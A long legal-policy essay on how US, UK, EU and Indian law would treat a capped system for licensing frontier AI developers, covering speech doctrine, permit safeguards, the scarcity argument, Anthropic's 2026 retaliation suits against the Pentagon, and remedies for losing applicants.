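The Supreme Court has not decided whether a model's answers are speech. Its nearest case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), on Florida and Texas laws limiting how social media companies remove or rank posts. The majority said that a company expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own content rules. It left open whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether a human has made an expressive choice if a platform lets an AI model decide which posts are hateful.

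A lower court faced the question directly in 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother in Florida blamed her 14-year-old son's suicide on his conversations with the company's chatbot. The company asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss most of the case on free speech grounds. She said she was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage, but she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

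People who use AI to say something of their own have a simpler case. In October 2024 a federal judge in California blocked most of a state law against deceptive election videos after Christopher Kohls sued. Kohls had made a parody with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect AI outputs as human speech made with a tool, but doubt that courts will recognise a model as a speaker with rights of its own. They note that the tool argument weakens as models act more independently, because the user controls less of the result.

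Beyond that, scholars disagree. Peter Salib, another law professor, argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that the developer does not intend any particular answer, so the answer is nobody's speech. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson reached the opposite conclusion in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), mainly because users have a right to listen as well as to speak.

In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the post office to hold back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court did so because the law burdened Americans who might want to read the material, even though the foreign writers had no obvious claim to American constitutional rights. Harvard Law Review connects this protection of listeners to two exemptions in current law, one in the export rules for widely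 available software and one in the sanctions law for informational materials.

The right to listen has limits. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that would shut down TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it, even though about 170 million Americans used the app. The Court assumed that the law affected speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and accepted the government's aim of keeping Americans' personal data from China.

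A licence to release a model to the public is more likely to count as a restraint on speech than a licence to train one, because training takes place in private and looks more like an industrial process. A developer would reply that it cannot publish a model it was not allowed to make. Courts have not settled that argument for AI, so a legislature would be wise to design the licence as if the First Amendment applied.

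### Three rules for permits

The Supreme Court has allowed some permit requirements for speech. Cities license parades, and states once licensed films. The safeguards the Court requires depend on how closely the official examines what the applicant wants to say.

The strictest rules come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without submitting it to the state's censors, who admitted they would have approved it. The Court overturned his conviction because an exhibitor could wait too long for a decision. A censorship scheme needs three safeguards:

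- The censor must, within a short fixed period, either issue a licence or go to court to stop the film.
- A court must decide promptly.
- The censor must prove that the law does not protect the film.

*City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988) deals with officials who have too much discretion. An Ohio city let its mayor decide who could put newspaper boxes on public pavements, on any terms he thought "necessary and reasonable". The *Plain Dealer* newspaper sued without applying for a permit. The Court allowed the suit because an editor who needs the mayor's favour may avoid criticising him, and because a court can rarely tell whether an official has used a vague standard to hide a political motive.

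The newspaper did not have to show that the mayor had treated it unfairly, but the Court limited such challenges to licences closely connected with expression. It gave building permits as an example of a requirement that officials could rarely use for censorship. A permit for a data centre looks like a building permit, while a licence to release a chatbot is more like the permit for newspaper boxes.

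The third case, *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), is more favourable to the government. Chicago required a permit for events of more than 50 people in its parks. Campaigners for legal marijuana, who had received some permits but not others, wanted the full *Freedman* safeguards. The Court refused to require them because officials did not look at what the campaigners intended to say. The rules were sufficient because they listed specific grounds for refusal, required a written explanation, gave officials at most 28 days to decide and allowed an appeal to the courts.

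Whether *Freedman* or *Thomas* applies to an AI licence would depend on the test for granting it. An inspector who asks the model how to make a pathogen, and refuses a licence because the answer is too informative, is judging content. Checking whether thieves could steal the model's weights involves no such judgment. A single licence could include both tests, and the pathogen test would need stronger safeguards.

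Mark and Scher think approval before release would probably survive as an "administrative" prior restraint if the procedure protects developers. They are much less confident about a system that classifies AI research as secret, because courts would treat it as a classic prior restraint and allow it only against a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. The government has occasionally met a similar test. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another publication printed much the same information.

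### Applying the rules to each method

Comparative selection is the hardest method to defend. If officials can reward "safety culture" or "the national interest", they have much the same freedom as Lakewood's mayor. Published weights would help, but a few points on a subjective criterion can still change the winner, and a court would struggle to tell whether those points were awarded for political reasons. The agency's choice would be easier to defend if it scored only things that another inspector could check, such as the result of a simulated break-in.

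Delay is another weakness. The 720 days that the FCC took over its early cellular hearings would be hard to reconcile with *Freedman*. Even Singapore's second data-centre competition took nearly five months after applications closed, while the maximum in Chicago was 28 days.

Officials may choose more freely when they are giving something away. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld vague standards for arts grants, partly because the government was acting as a patron and artists could still work without its money. An AI agency would likewise have more freedom to rank developers that want free time on a public supercomputer than companies that want permission to use their own computers.

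A lottery removes officials' discretion over who is selected, and a court can check whether the draw was random without deciding whose model is better. The entry test would still need objective criteria, a deadline and access to the courts, and the agency would have to hold the draw on a fixed date so that officials could not postpone it indefinitely. Weighted odds would probably be acceptable if the law fixed the weights and tied them to inspection results, but not if staff could give applicants extra entries at their own discretion.

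Allocating licences first come, first served has similar advantages and a direct precedent. Chicago could refuse a park permit if someone had already applied for the same place and time. But a group that was refused could try another park or weekend, whereas a developer might wait years for a licence to become available.

An auction also limits discretion, since the highest qualified bid wins, but the price is a problem because it normally doesn't depend on the cost of processing the application. In *Cox v. New Hampshire* (1941), the Supreme Court let a city charge marchers for the cost of administering and policing a parade. Two years later, in *Murdock v. Pennsylvania*, it struck down a town's flat licence tax on Jehovah's Witnesses who sold religious literature, because the government may not charge people for using a constitutional right.

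Special charges on the means of communication are also suspect. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Court struck down a tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, partly because exemptions meant only a few large publishers paid it. A charge on the training compute of five frontier developers would face the same objection. The government could answer that computing power has many uses besides speech, and that the price is meant to ration permits, not to punish publishers.

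Christoph's risk multipliers raise another difficulty under *Forsyth County v. Nationalist Movement* (1992). A Georgia county charged demonstrators up to $1,000 a day, depending on an official's estimate of the cost of keeping order. The Court struck down the fee because the official had no clear standard and would have to consider how angry the message might make people. A multiplier based on measured security would be easier to defend than one based on an evaluator's view of how users might misuse a model's answers.

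A lottery with an objective entry test therefore has the best chance of surviving a free-speech challenge, because it limits officials' discretion without charging for speech. But a $5 million entry fee to keep out casual applicants could fail under *Murdock* for the same reason as an auction price. A refundable deposit or a demanding security inspection would be safer, although a deposit that only rich companies could raise might still be challenged.

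None of this justifies the cap itself. A qualified developer that loses a fair draw can still challenge the legal limit of five models, and the government would need evidence that a stricter safety test would not be enough, as it would in Europe.

### Broadcasting and the scarcity argument

The best precedent for limiting the number of speakers comes from radio. In *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943), the networks challenged FCC rules that restricted their contracts with local stations. The Supreme Court upheld the rules. It reasoned that radio, unlike other forms of expression, could not be open to everyone, because stations on the same frequency interfere with each other. The government could therefore refuse someone a licence without violating free speech.

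The Court went further in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969). A small Pennsylvania station had broadcast an attack on the journalist Fred Cook, and the FCC ordered it to give him time to reply. The government could not normally make a newspaper print a reply. The Court upheld the order because there were many more would-be broadcasters than frequencies, so the government could require those who received a licence to share it. The Court put the public's interest in hearing different views above the broadcaster's interest in controlling its station.

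If a government capped AI licences at five and nine companies wanted them, the shortage would exist only because of the cap. If the government could cite that shortage as grounds for choosing who gets a licence, a state could also limit a city to two newspapers and then cite the scarcity of newspapers as grounds for choosing their owners.

A cap on AI models also reduces the amount of speech, leaving the public with less to read and use, even if it improves safety. A limit on broadcast stations has the opposite effect, because preventing interference lets more people be heard.

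Later cases support this distinction. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Court refused to apply *Red Lion* to cable television because cable did not have broadcasting's physical limits. It also said that a market dominated by a few companies was not enough to justify applying the broadcasting rule. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), it refused to apply *Red Lion* to the internet. High training costs would therefore be a weak reason to apply the rule to AI, because they are not a physical limit like the shortage of frequencies.

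The closest parallel is a dispute over cable television in Los Angeles. The city planned to auction a single franchise for one area. Preferred Communications did not take part in the auction but asked to lay its own cables, claiming that the utility poles had room for more than one company. In *City of Los Angeles v. Preferred Communications* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that the company had a possible free speech claim and sent the case back to the lower courts to examine the facts. An appeals court later found the limit of one operator unnecessary and unconstitutional, even though the city had used an auction.

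The result would depend on the reason for the cap:

| Reason for the cap | How well the broadcasting argument fits |
|---|---|
| Too few grid connections | Fairly well, but it justifies rationing connections and not models |
| Too few examiners | Poorly, because the government can hire more |
| A ceiling on total risk | Partly, if one developer's work makes another's more dangerous |
| Political preference for a small industry | Very poorly |

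A cap on total risk somewhat resembles radio licensing, because developers in a race can make each other less safe. But they do not interfere with anyone's ability to speak. The government would therefore do better to defend the cap as a safety measure under intermediate scrutiny than to claim the special freedom that *Red Lion* gave it to regulate broadcasters.

Even that freedom has limits. The Court warned in *NBC* that the case would have been different if the FCC had chosen among applicants for their political views or on some other capricious basis. The Court may also overrule *Red Lion*, which Justice Clarence Thomas said in 2009 he was open to reconsidering.

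### Anthropic's retaliation claims

Whatever the licensing rules say, a company can also claim that officials punished it for its opinions. Anthropic made this claim against the Pentagon in 2026. The government was acting partly as a customer, not as a licensing authority, but the two resulting rulings show what a rejected applicant would have to prove.

The Pentagon had asked for the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic would not give up its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly rejected the Pentagon's terms on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that military contractors could not do any business with it. He then issued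 formal designations under two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

The company won the first case on 27 August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out a three-part test. The company must prove that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response was severe enough to deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. If the company proves all three, the government must show that it *would* have done the same anyway, not just that it *could* have.

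Judge Rita Lin found evidence of the government's motive in its own statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and the Pentagon's memo said the risk had grown because of the company's hostility in the press. Lin rejected the government's argument that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms in silence. The restrictions had been in place for two years, during which Anthropic received a top-secret clearance after an 18-month check. Nothing in the record mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. Even after the designation, a Pentagon official told the company that a deal was "very close".

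The government also asked for the more lenient test used when it manages its employees and contractors, which weighs their speech against the government's needs. Lin ruled that banning contractors' unrelated business went far beyond managing a contract and was an exercise of sovereign power, although she thought Anthropic would win under either test. Refusing to license a private company's product is plainly an exercise of sovereign power too, so a licensing agency would have little claim to the lenient test.

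Thayer (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Thayer had also filed a brief for the government in the second case.

Anthropic lost that case on 25 September, when the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had excluded the company because it refused an essential contract term and not because of its views on AI policy, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system built on Claude might not respond when needed, since Anthropic could train its restrictions into the model. Judge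 Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that contractors would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labelled a threat to national security.

The two courts disagreed about the government's motive, but they were also examining different measures. The law in the California case concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority in Washington ruled that this wording did not require a bad motive, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. Lin was also considering a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors, which looked more like punishment than the Pentagon's decision to remove a product from its own supply chain.

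On 13 October Anthropic asked the Washington court to reconsider, with either the same three judges or all its active judges. Anthropic argued that the majority had ignored "straightforward evidence" of retaliation, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had appeared by the start of December. Until the court changes its ruling, the second designation stays in force despite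 Anthropic's victory in California.

A developer that loses a licence contest would usually have weaker evidence of retaliation than Anthropic had. Officials who attack a company on social media give it evidence of their motive. In a scored contest, they could instead quietly take three points off the company's score, and the agency could then argue that it would have lost anyway. Retaliation would be easier to notice in a lottery or an auction, where officials would have to disqualify the company.

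The Washington ruling points to another danger, which is that an agency could require every licensed developer to let the government use its model without restrictions, and then refuse a licence to a critic for rejecting that condition. If the company claimed that officials had punished it for its principles, the agency would say that it had only enforced its terms. A statute could prevent much of this by listing the conditions that the agency may attach to a licence.

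## What losing applicants can win in court

Most losing applicants will have more ordinary complaints than retaliation. They may say that officials changed the rules, scored applications wrongly, helped a friend, preferred a local company or refused to listen. Courts have heard all of these complaints in disputes over telephone, cannabis, liquor and gambling licences.

A court that finds a mistake usually cancels the decision and tells officials to decide again. It rarely gives the licence to the company that sued, and that company may lose again when officials make the new decision.

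### Undisclosed or changed criteria

Applicants can compete fairly only if they know what officials are looking for. British procurement law, much of which came from the European Union, requires an authority to publish its main criteria and their weights in advance and then follow them. The authority may not later change an essential condition if bidders might have made a substantially different offer under the new one.

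But it need not list everything that could gain or lose an applicant marks, as the High Court judge Joanna Smith (2026) explained in *The New Lottery Company Limited v The Gambling Commission*. If an AI agency published "protection against theft" as a criterion, assessors could probably reward a developer for rehearsing its response to a break-in. They could not add points for national ownership if the rules did not mention it.

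American agencies must also follow their own rules and change them only as the law allows. Alabama's medical cannabis commission has had repeated trouble with this. A 2021 law let it issue up to five licences to companies that would grow, process and sell the drug themselves. It announced its first winners in June 2023 but suspended the awards four days later, after finding inconsistencies in how it had added up the scores.

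The commission made new awards in August. A losing company, Alabama Always, sued because commissioners had discussed the choice in private, and the commission withdrew those awards too. For a third round in December, it adopted an emergency rule that let commissioners set aside the outside assessors' scores and rank the applicants themselves after short presentations.

In January 2024 a Montgomery judge, James Anderson, stopped the commission from issuing the five licences. In April 2025 he ruled that the emergency rule was invalid and cancelled the awards that depended on it. The commission appealed. Almost four years after Alabama legalised medical cannabis, patients still could not buy it. The commission had changed its method to correct earlier mistakes, and the change gave losing applicants a new reason to sue.

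A federal AI agency would face the same temptation to hurry, because rewriting its criteria properly would take a long time. According to Mark and Scher, the White House can take up to 90 days to review a draft rule, the public then usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second White House review can take another 90. Together these steps can take 210 to 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. Approval of new application forms can take more than 200 days, although some of this work could happen at the same time.

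Agencies can skip public comment for good cause, such as an emergency, but courts read that exception narrowly. Mark and Scher therefore want Congress to exempt AI licensing from these procedures. Including the exemption in the original statute would be safer than relying on an emergency rule after losing a lawsuit.

### Scoring errors

Judges are reluctant to score applications themselves. Under the British rules, a losing bidder has to show a "manifest error", meaning a clear mistake by officials that affected the result. A flaw in an assessor's reasoning is not enough if a reasonable assessor could still have given the same score.

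The contest to run Britain's National Lottery shows how hard this test is to meet. The law allows only one licence at a time, and the Gambling Commission offered it for a ten-year term. Four companies submitted final bids in October 2021. Allwyn scored 87.18 per cent and won. Camelot, which had run the lottery since it began in 1994, scored 85.67 per cent.

The New Lottery Company, part of the businessman Richard Desmond's media group, failed 12 pass-or-fail criteria, so the Commission did not rank its bid, which would have scored 57.5 per cent. The company had spent £17 million on the bid and sued for more than £1 billion in lost profits. To win its main claim, it had to prove that it should have passed all 12 and that both higher-scoring rivals should have been excluded from the contest.

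The judge rejected all of TNLC's claims in April 2026. In July the Court of Appeal refused to hear an appeal, according to the Gambling Commission's *Court of Appeal refuses TNLC permission to appeal* (2026).

The lawsuit may have cost the company more than losing the contest did. In her costs ruling, *The New Lottery Company Limited & Anor v The Gambling Commission* (2026), the judge ordered it to pay its opponents' legal bills on a basis especially generous to them. The company had made serious allegations, including bias, and dropped many of them shortly before or during the trial. The judge noted that cutting the Commission's costs by 20 per cent would save about £4 million, which puts those costs at around £20 million. The company also had to pay Allwyn's costs. Hogan Lovells' *High Court awards full indemnity costs in £1.3 billion National Lottery litigation* (2026), a press release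 from the Commission's lawyers, says the court ordered the company to pay 75 per cent up front.

Camelot had a more plausible case because it had lost by only 1.51 percentage points. It sued 16 days after the result, and under the procurement rules its claim automatically stopped the Commission from signing an agreement with Allwyn. In September 2022 Camelot stopped trying to block the award and said it would seek only damages, according to the Gambling Commission's *Update on fourth National Lottery licence* (2022). Allwyn bought Camelot in February 2023 for about £120 million, and Camelot dropped its case.

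So no court decided whether officials had been right about those 1.51 points. If the winner of an AI licence bought the runner-up, the purchase might also end the lawsuit, and it would remove a competitor.

Losing bidders can succeed when the mistakes are plain. In 2016 the High Court found that Britain's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority had wrongly scored bids for a contract to clean up old nuclear sites, and that a losing group should have won. The authority paid the losers nearly £100 million and ended the winner's contract early.

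Illinois planned to award 75 licences for cannabis shops by 1 May 2020. More than 900 companies applied, and consultants marked the applications. In September the state announced that only 21 companies had perfect scores and that it would draw lots among them for all 75 licences. This led to a dispute, because the rules reserved five of the 250 points for companies owned by military veterans, so no other company could get a perfect score. Some losing applicants also complained that assessors had given different marks to identical answers.

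After several companies sued, the state let losing applicants correct their applications or ask for new scores. In 2021 the legislature added 110 licences, half of them for a draw open to companies that had scored at least 85 per cent. The draws took place that July and August, but a judge in Chicago barred the state from issuing the licences while he considered claims from companies the state had left out. Another judge lifted the order in May 2022. The state issued the first licences in July, nearly 27 months after the original deadline.

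A British court would probably uphold an AI licence award decided by a narrow margin, such as 81 points to 79.5, even if the better developer had lost, because the court looks for clear mistakes and does not choose the best applicant itself. Officials who assign applicants to broad categories have fewer marks to defend, but each decision at the boundary between categories matters more.

### Favouritism and corruption

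American courts normally overturn a decision by an official who had a direct financial interest in it, even if an honest official might have decided the same way. If the official had no such interest, the courts presume that he or she acted honestly, so a losing applicant needs strong evidence of bias. Indian courts can also rely on Article 14 of the constitution, which guarantees equality before the law and forbids arbitrary decisions.

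India's Supreme Court used Article 14 to cancel 122 telephone licences in 2012. The telecommunications department had awarded them first come, first served, together with radio frequencies, for a fee set in 2001. Singhvi (2012), in *Centre for Public Interest Litigation v Union of India*, described how the minister had changed the queue:

- On 24 September 2007 the department announced that it would accept applications until 1 October. The minister later decided to consider only those received by 25 September, and the public did not learn of this until January 2008. The change helped several property companies that had no experience in telecommunications and had applied on 24 September.
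- In January 2008 he also changed what "first" meant. Priority went to the companies that were quickest to meet the payment conditions, not the quickest to apply. Companies that had heard about this in advance had their bank guarantees ready.

Some companies that applied in 2004 or 2006 fell behind others that applied in August or September 2007. Three of the winners soon sold shares to foreign companies for a total of about 245 billion rupees, which suggested that the licences were worth far more than the fee.

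The Court cancelled the licences with effect four months later and ordered the government to hold an auction. It also made three companies that had sold shares pay 50 million rupees each, and four others 5 million each. It did not cancel licences from before 2008, because their holders were not parties to the case. The government held the auction in November 2012.

A criminal court acquitted the former minister, A. Raja, and the other defendants in 2017, and investigators appealed. A court can therefore cancel a licence for unfairness even if prosecutors cannot prove a crime. The claimants in the licence case were campaign groups and citizens, not losing applicants. American federal courts would probably have turned most of them away, because they had suffered no particular injury of their own.

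Justice Singhvi also criticised the first come, first served method, because people with friends in government are likely to hear about licences early. He called a well-publicised auction "perhaps the best method" but then wrote that the state had a duty to auction natural resources. The government asked the Court whether this duty applied to all natural resources.

In September 2012, five judges of the Supreme Court of India said that auctions may be preferable but that the constitution does not require them for every natural resource, The Hindu reported. Judges can still strike down a method that is patently unfair, according to the Court's official summary (2012). Frontline's *Natural Resources* (2012) adds that the Court limited the earlier ruling to radio spectrum.

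The scope of that ruling has remained a practical problem. In December 2023 the government asked the Court to confirm that the government could assign spectrum without an auction in suitable cases. The Court's registrar refused to accept the application because it was really a request to reconsider the judgment, according to LiveLaw's *'Misconceived' : Supreme Court Registry Rejects Centre's Application To Clarify 2G Case Verdict* (2024). An Indian AI agency would have more freedom, because permission to train a model is not a natural resource. It could probably use a contest or a lottery if it published the rules and followed them.

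### Preference for local companies

States often favour their own residents when they award valuable licences. The Commerce Clause of the US Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states. The Supreme Court has long held that the clause also prevents states from discriminating against each other's businesses, even if Congress has passed no law, and lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause. A state that discriminates must show a legitimate purpose that no neutral rule could achieve, and few states succeed.

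Maine required all officers and directors of a medical cannabis dispensary to live in the state. The three residents who owned Northeast Patients Group, a dispensary, wanted to sell it to a company with out-of-state owners. In *Northeast Patients Group v. United Cannabis Patients and Caregivers of Maine* (2022), a federal appeals court ruled that the requirement was unconstitutional and upheld an order against enforcing it. The dissenting judge did not see why the Constitution should protect competition in a drug that federal law prohibited.

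New York gave extra priority to some applicants with cannabis convictions, but only if the convictions were under New York law. The majority owner of two companies called Variscite had been convicted in Michigan. In *Variscite NY Four v. New York State Cannabis Control Board* (2025), another appeals court ruled that the preference discriminated against people from other states. It sent the case back to the trial judge to reconsider whether to halt part of the licensing programme.

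Neither court gave the company a licence. When the claim succeeds, the state has to stop using the preference, and the company can compete on equal terms. The company has to sue early. In 2023 an appeals court refused to halt licensing in Illinois over a similar preference, partly because the claimants had waited too long and a halt would have hurt companies that had already won the draws.

An AI developer would have a stronger claim than a cannabis company. AI is legal under federal law, so the dissenting judge's main argument in the Maine case would not apply. California probably could not reserve licences for developers headquartered there, but it could require every licensed developer, wherever it is based, to open its records to state inspectors.

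The dormant Commerce Clause limits the states but not Congress, which could reserve federal licences for companies from certain states or allow the states to prefer their own companies. A rejected company would then have to rely on the much weaker argument that the preference had no rational basis. The doctrine therefore matters most if states begin to license AI before Congress does.

### Denial of a hearing

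The US Constitution forbids the government from taking someone's property without due process of law, which usually means notice, reasons and a chance to answer. An applicant for a new licence must first show that it has property at stake. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the Supreme Court said that a person needs a legitimate claim to a benefit under existing rules, not just a hope of receiving it.

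Under open licensing, a developer that passes the test may have such a claim if the law says that everyone who passes gets a licence. Under a cap, that developer must still win a contest, lottery or auction, so it probably has no claim to the licence itself. Mark and Scher consider the due process risk for AI licensing negligible, but they advise the government to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

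A statute could, for example, entitle a developer that passes the safety test to enter the draw. The agency would then have to give its reasons before removing a qualified developer from the draw, but it would not have to hold a hearing for every developer whose name was not drawn.

If an applicant has a legitimate claim, judges decide how much procedure it deserves by weighing what the applicant stands to lose, how far a fuller hearing would reduce the risk of a mistake, and how much the hearing would burden the government. A developer accused of hiding a security breach would have a good argument for a hearing, because witnesses could help establish the facts. A hearing would help little if the only dispute was whether the agency had added up the scores correctly.

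Applicants have sometimes won even when nobody had promised them a licence. In *Hornsby v. Allen* (1964), a woman in Atlanta claimed that she met every requirement for a liquor licence but that the city had refused her without giving reasons. She said that licences depended on the approval of the local aldermen. A federal appeals court ruled that if she was right, the city had denied her due process. It held that officials needed standards that applicants could know in advance, and had to base each decision on evidence that the applicant could answer.

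In *Hornsby*, the appeals court told the trial judge that if the applicant proved her claims, he should stop the city from refusing licences until it had adopted proper standards and procedures. It did not award her a licence. The case is weaker authority today, because *Roth* later made courts ask first whether the applicant had a legitimate claim to the licence. It would still help an AI developer most against an agency that had published no standards.

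A statute can give applicants more rights than the Constitution requires. The Communications Act did so for radio applicants, which is why *Ashbacker* required the FCC to hold comparative hearings. Alabama's cannabis law also lets rejected applicants ask for an investigative hearing, which gave losing companies another way to prolong the dispute.

### The European duty to hold a competition

In Europe a company can also complain that the authorities held no competition. Promoimpresa ran a tourist business on the shore of Lake Garda under a permit from the local authorities. Italian law automatically extended such permits, eventually until the end of 2020. In *Promoimpresa* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Services Directive forbids automatic extensions where suitable sites are scarce, and that the authorities must hold a properly advertised competition instead. Where the Directive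 does not apply, the EU treaties can still forbid an extension without a competition if companies from other member states might be interested.

The highest Dutch administrative court, the Council of State, adopted a similar rule the same year. The town of Vlaardingen allowed only one amusement arcade with gambling machines, and the award of the licence led to a dispute. The court ruled that when there are fewer licences than applicants, the authority must give everyone interested a real chance to compete. Before applications open, it must announce that a licence is available, how long companies have to apply, how it will choose and what criteria it will use.

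The Services Directive excludes gambling, so the Dutch court based its rule on the general principle of equality. A Dutch authority that awarded a limited number of licences to train AI models would therefore have to let rivals compete for them, even where the Directive did not apply.

A government that introduced a cap might want to give the first licences to developers already on the market. American courts might allow this, as they did for the two established food vendors in New Orleans. In Europe, a newcomer could argue that the government had never given it a chance to compete.

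But applicants with a right to a competition can wait years for one. Italy's parliament kept extending permits for beach businesses after *Promoimpresa*, and in 2024 it extended many of them until September 2027, more than 11 years after the ruling.

### Remedies for models that change every few months

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and released Mythos 5 in June. None of the remedies in these cases arrived that quickly:

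| Remedy | Example | Time taken | Number of licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescoring | Illinois offers losing applicants new scores | 11 months to the last main draw | Unchanged |
| Fresh contest | India cancels telephone licences and holds an auction | 9 months after the ruling and 58 after the original awards | The auction replaces the cancelled licences |
| Extra licences | Illinois legislature adds cannabis licences | 12 months from the new law to the first licences | Up from 75 to 185 |
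| Damages | British nuclear authority pays losing bidders | 36 months from the award to the settlement | Unchanged |

These times are only a rough guide, because the legal systems differ and Illinois used two remedies at once.

Rescoring could be quick if an official had used the wrong weight, but it would be harder if the court found fault with the safety assessment. Officials would then have to decide whether to score the model described in the original application or the developer's current one. The original model might no longer be worth releasing, but scoring current models would amount to a new contest, because every applicant would have had extra time to improve. Scores for a developer's security and its record of reporting incidents would go out of date more slowly.

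A court that orders a new contest also has to decide whether the original winners can keep operating in the meantime. Stopping them cuts off customers who did nothing wrong, but letting them carry on gives them income and experience that will help them win again. American judges can leave an unlawful decision in force while the agency corrects it, after weighing how serious the mistake was against the disruption that cancelling the decision would cause. For an AI licence, a sensible compromise would be to let the winners keep running their existing models but not train new ones.

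The court could instead stop the agency from issuing licences until the court has decided the case. This protects the losing applicant but delays everyone else. The automatic suspension in the National Lottery case cut Allwyn's time to prepare from 22 months to 16. The Commission later let Allwyn start with the old system and finish its improvements afterwards. An AI developer's leading model could become outdated during a six-month delay.

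A suspension can also reward established companies for suing. Camelot kept running the lottery throughout the dispute, and an AI company with a model already on sale could gain from keeping newcomers out for a few more months. Judges can discourage this by making a challenger promise that, if its claim fails, it will pay for the losses the delay causes.

Awarding damages does not interrupt anyone's work, but the US government is generally immune from such claims unless Congress agrees to them. The Administrative Procedure Act lets judges cancel decisions and issue orders, but not award compensation. Even if Congress allowed claims, a losing developer would usually have to show that it would have won the licence. The court would also struggle to estimate the profits of a model that the developer never released.

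A law could instead refund the cost of applying whenever officials broke the rules. The New Lottery Company at first asked only for the £17 million it had spent on its bid, and later claimed £1 billion. Such a refund would give an AI agency a reason to be careful without putting a billion dollars at stake in every contest, but it would not satisfy a developer that had lost its place in the market.

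### Extra licences and a cap set for safety

Issuing extra licences is an attractive way to settle a dispute, because the losing applicants get licences and the winners keep theirs. Illinois could do this because one more cannabis shop does little harm, but extra AI licences could defeat the purpose of the cap.

In the earlier example, five developers each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a year. Their combined risk is 4.9 per cent, just under a ceiling of 5 per cent. A sixth licence would raise the combined risk to 5.9 per cent. If the government increased the number of licences in the same proportion as Illinois did, there would be 12 developers and a combined risk of 11.4 per cent.

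The damage from an extra licence depends on why the government set the cap. It is less dangerous if the cap reflects only a shortage of examiners or a political preference for a small industry.

What a losing applicant can win also depends on who sets the limit on licences. In Illinois the legislature, not a judge, added the extra 110 licences. If Congress wrote "no more than five licences" into a statute, a court could not order the agency to issue a sixth and would have to cancel an existing award to make room. An agency that had set the limit itself could raise it to end an embarrassing lawsuit, unless a statute forbade any settlement that takes the total above the limit.

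If the cap limits total training compute instead of the number of companies, a court could make room for another developer without adding risk in the same way. Suppose five developers each had a fifth of the total and another had been wrongly refused. All six could then have a sixth each. The original winners would each lose about 17 per cent of their allowance, and they might sue if they had paid for it or built a data centre to use it.

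Another possibility is to give a wrongly rejected developer the next free place. If five licences each lasted two years and expired one at a time at regular intervals, a place would open about every five months, which is less time than most of these lawsuits took. The developer would still have to pass the current safety test.

After a faulty lottery, even that might be too generous, since the developer lost only a chance of winning. Suppose seven developers entered a draw for five licences and the agency wrongly excluded an eighth. With all eight in the draw, each would have had a 62.5 per cent chance. The agency could hold a separate draw that gives the excluded developer the same chance of getting the next available licence.

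## Whether licences survive resale, revocation and a change of government

Making a licence harder to revoke encourages its holder to invest, but it also makes dangerous work harder to stop. A developer needs years to recover the cost of a secure data centre, so investors want a licence that nobody can take away in the meantime. A safety regulator wants to be able to withdraw the licence the same day it learns that a model can help someone make a pathogen.

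### When a licence counts as property

American law protects a licence more strongly if it counts as property. The government must then follow a fair procedure to take it away, and may have to compensate the holder.

*The New Property* (Reich, 1964) argued that Americans increasingly depended on wealth handed out by government, such as pensions, contracts and licences. Some licences were valuable because the government limited their number. A New York taxi owner paid the city $200 a year for a medallion, the metal badge that licenses a taxi. The owner could sell it for more than $20,000, because the city had issued no new transferable medallions since 1937.

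But licence holders had weaker rights than landowners. The government had to pay the owner if it took a house to build a road, but a television station would get nothing if the government took away its licence so that another town could use the channel. Reich quotes a 1940 Supreme Court ruling that a broadcasting licence does not give its holder "anything in the nature of a property right". The Communications Act allows licence holders to use frequencies for limited periods but not to own them.

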